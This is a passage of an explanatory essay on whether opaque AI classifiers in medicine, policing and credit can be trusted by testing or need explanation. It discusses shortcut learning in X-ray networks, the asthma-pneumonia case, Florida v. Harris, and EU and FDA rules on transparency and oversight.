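Britain is now running a trial with more than six times as many women as the Swedish one, so it should reveal more about uncommon cancers. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, to test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. A specialist will still look at every scan.

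### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A model can score well on tests and still have a fault that would kill people. Caruana (2017) recounts the best-known case in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. In the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home and the others admitted to hospital. A neural network was the most accurate.

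Another of the models, a list of readable rules, was less accurate. One rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and go to a doctor sooner. Doctors consider them at high risk and treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. They survive more often because of that treatment, and a hospital that followed the model might have withheld it.

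Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model that puts an asthmatic's risk at 5%, half that of other patients, matches the death rates in the records. If hospitals then send 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 would die instead of 50.

Reading the model was clearly a better way to find this fault than testing it. Testing it on another hospital's records would probably not have exposed the fault, because doctors there would also treat asthmatics aggressively. The records describe what happens to patients under existing care, which using the model would have changed. A randomised trial could have revealed the danger, but only after asthmatics had died in it.

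But the researchers found the rule in a different model trained on the same data, and only inferred that the neural network had learned it too. Caruana is "pretty sure" that it had, and they decided not to use the network on patients. The rule correctly summarized the data, so it was alarming only to someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The readable rules had also missed something. Years later, researchers at Microsoft and Cornell improved a kind of model called a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

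score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Each f can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can see, for example, how the risk changes with age and redraw the curve if it is wrong. On the old pneumonia data, this model was as accurate as the best neural networks. It had learned the asthma pattern, and had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, presumably for the same reason. The team's short list of rules contained neither of these other two patterns. If the team had trusted the list to reveal everything dangerous in the data, and corrected the network only for asthma, heart patients would still have been at risk.

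Caruana points out that the pattern isn't wrong in itself. An insurer forecasting costs should use it, because the insurer needs to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they actually get. Whether a model is safe depends on how people will use its predictions, which no one can tell from its score on past data.

The case is strong evidence against trusting test scores alone, but weaker evidence against opaque image classifiers. This is because asthma is a single entry in a patient's record that a reader can recognise at once, while an X-ray network has no part labelled "asthma" for a reader to find.

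### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Researchers have found similar faults in image networks, though finding them required other methods. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

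| New X-rays from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both training hospitals, mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Hospitals in Indiana, which supplied no training pictures | 0.815 |

The network did better on the mixture than on either part because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai pictures (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). In the full collection, 91.5% of the pictures with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and so did 20.1% of the pictures without it. A program could ignore the lungs and rate every Mount Sinai picture as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. Given one picture with pneumonia and one without, it would rank the pair correctly whenever the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both pictures come from the same hospital, and the program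 would be right half the time. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86. When the researchers tried this on their test pictures, the AUC was 0.861.

To test whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new pictures from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

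Testing at a new site gave the warning here, though scoring each training hospital separately would also have given one, without any pictures from Indiana. Inspection then helped to explain the result. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from the two training institutions. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. The researchers also looked through the pictures themselves and found that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

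#### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

During the pandemic, many developers repeated the mistake in an extreme form. They trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and healthy X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set. It fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for another, which had seemed safer because all its X-rays came from a single region.

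Testing at new sites again revealed a problem, and saliency maps suggested its cause. The maps highlighted the edges of the pictures and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then checked this by editing the pictures. In one example, they replaced the marker on a COVID-19 picture with one from a negative picture. The network still gave the right answer, but its odds that the patient had COVID-19 dropped from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

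They also warn that testing at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex from an X-ray will keep some of its accuracy at the second hospital, even if it detects no sign of the disease. They conclude that hospitals should require explanation techniques before using such a network, but their results support a slightly different conclusion. The maps helped suggest what to test, and the convincing evidence came from changing one thing in a picture and watching the output, much as Pomerleau had done to find the grass. This method requires no understanding of the network's roughly 7 million parameters.

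### Two failures in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a program that looks for guns in security camera footage flagged a student holding a crisp packet at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it because they saw there was no gun. The principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police handcuffed the student.

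The classifier made a mistake that anyone looking at the picture could correct, and someone did correct it, so an explanation of the network would have added nothing. Like the Swedish trial, the school had a person reviewing the classifier's output, but it had no reliable way for that person's decision to stop the response the classifier had triggered.

The other case concerns Waymo's driverless taxis, which illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district counted at least 19 incidents in the autumn of 2025, including several after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further incidents in January 2026, and federal accident investigators opened an inquiry. The fault may not have been in recognising the buses, because a taxi's software does much more than classify pictures.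 Cameras on the buses were enough to detect the violations, but preventing them was harder. Engineers who don't know why a system fails can't be confident that an update has fixed it.

### A dog's test record

Long before neural networks became common, courts had to decide how far people may rely on police drug dogs, which are also opaque classifiers. Nobody can say exactly how a dog recognises cocaine, and the dog can't explain why it signalled.

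In 2006, a Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate. Harris seemed nervous, had an open can of beer and refused a search. The officer walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo signalled at the driver's door. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Some weeks later, the officer stopped Harris again. Aldo signalled at the same door, but the officer found nothing.

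Florida's supreme court ruled that prosecutors relying on a dog's signal had to produce a fixed list of evidence, including the dog's record in the field. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its signal justifies a search. A court can presume the same if the dog has recently completed training that tested its ability. The defendant may challenge this by questioning the officer, disputing the standard of the tests or arguing that the officer cued the dog.

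The ruling accepts reliability in place of an explanation, as reliabilists do, and gives more weight to controlled tests than to field records. Kagan argued that field records are misleading. If a dog misses hidden drugs, the police usually don't search and never learn of the mistake. If it signals at a car with no drugs in it, it may have smelled drugs that were there the day before. In a controlled test, the trainer knows where the drugs are and can tell whether the dog is right.

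This reasoning suits dogs better than X-ray networks. Zech and colleagues' network did very well in a controlled test because the test X-rays came from the same hospitals as the training X-rays. Medicine also has better field records than the police do, since biopsies identify false alarms and the Swedish researchers could count the cancers that were diagnosed later.

How often a dog's signals are right on the road depends on the share of cars that contain drugs, as well as on the dog's accuracy in tests. Suppose a dog signals at 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If 20 of 1,000 cars contain drugs, it will signal at 18 of those and 49 others, so only 27% of its signals will be right. If the police use it only on cars they already suspect, and 200 in 1,000 contain drugs, it will signal at 180 of those and 40 others, so 82% will be right. The court required judges to consider all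 the circumstances, so they can take this into account.

The decision applies only to searches. Police who search a car find out within minutes whether the dog was right, and no court would convict someone of possessing drugs just because a dog had signalled.

### A refused phone contract

A person who is refused credit can't check the decision in this way, because without the loan nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. In Case C-203/22, heard by the EU's Court of Justice, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that meant.

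The court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result, concisely and in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

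So the ruling doesn't require simulatability. A company that printed out 100 million parameters would break the rule, even though it had disclosed everything. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out for a black box by running it again with different data. If the program refuses an applicant with an income of €1,800 but accepts the same application with €2,000, the lender can tell her so without knowing the program's intermediate steps.

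The word "actually" is the harder part to satisfy, because the court would not accept a post-hoc explanation that sounds reasonable but doesn't match what the program did. In Norvig's example of the bank that blames a lack of collateral, changing the collateral and rerunning the program would show whether the stated reason was true for that applicant. But a few reruns don't show the principles behind a decision, especially in a network where the effect of one input depends on the others. It is still uncertain how much more a lender with a large neural network has to provide.

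The court wanted people to have enough information to contest a decision. Under *Florida v. Harris*, people can also contest a decision, but by challenging the dog's record instead of its reasons. The difference depends more on the kind of decision than on the continent, since a law from the 1970s also requires American lenders to give the main reasons when they refuse credit.

### The EU's AI Act

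The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include programs that assess people's credit or shortlist job applicants, and many that form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Three of its requirements bear on understanding:

- Transparency (Article 13): developers must make a system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions have to state how accurate it is and the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe.
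- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for a tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule or stop it.
- Explanation (Article 86): someone whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that made it for the main elements of the decision and the role the system played.

None of these rules requires anyone to describe the steps inside a network. Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern the network's behaviour, which testing can reveal. Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit and recruitment, but generally not medical devices. A rejected job applicant would therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram Transpara has scored usually would not. The citizens' juries made nearly the same distinction.

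Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much people can use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on which systems count as high-risk.

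### What the FDA asks of imaging software

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell software that analyses medical images. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. A company usually has to show only that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which rarely requires a randomised trial like MASAI.

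For software that points out suspicious places on a scan, the FDA's rules require:

- a description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations
- tests of how accurate the software is by itself
- tests of whether it helps the doctors who will use it
- a label stating which patients and scanners it is for, and when it may fail

A description of the main components falls far short of explaining what a trained network computes. The requirement to test how doctors perform with the software is more demanding than it sounds, because people in experiments have often done worse with an AI than the AI did alone. However, these tests commonly use stored scans, and doctors may behave differently when a real patient is waiting.

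American law treats understanding as a substitute for regulation in one area. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA review if the doctor can independently examine the basis for its advice and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so such software needs the FDA's permission however well its makers can explain it.

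The FDA also lets a company submit a list of planned changes, with the tests that each new version must pass, and then release those versions without applying again. This partly addresses the problem that a trial tests only one version, but the planned tests can miss some changes in behaviour. For example, a new version that had started to rely on a hospital's metal tokens could still pass if every test picture came from the hospitals that had supplied the training pictures.
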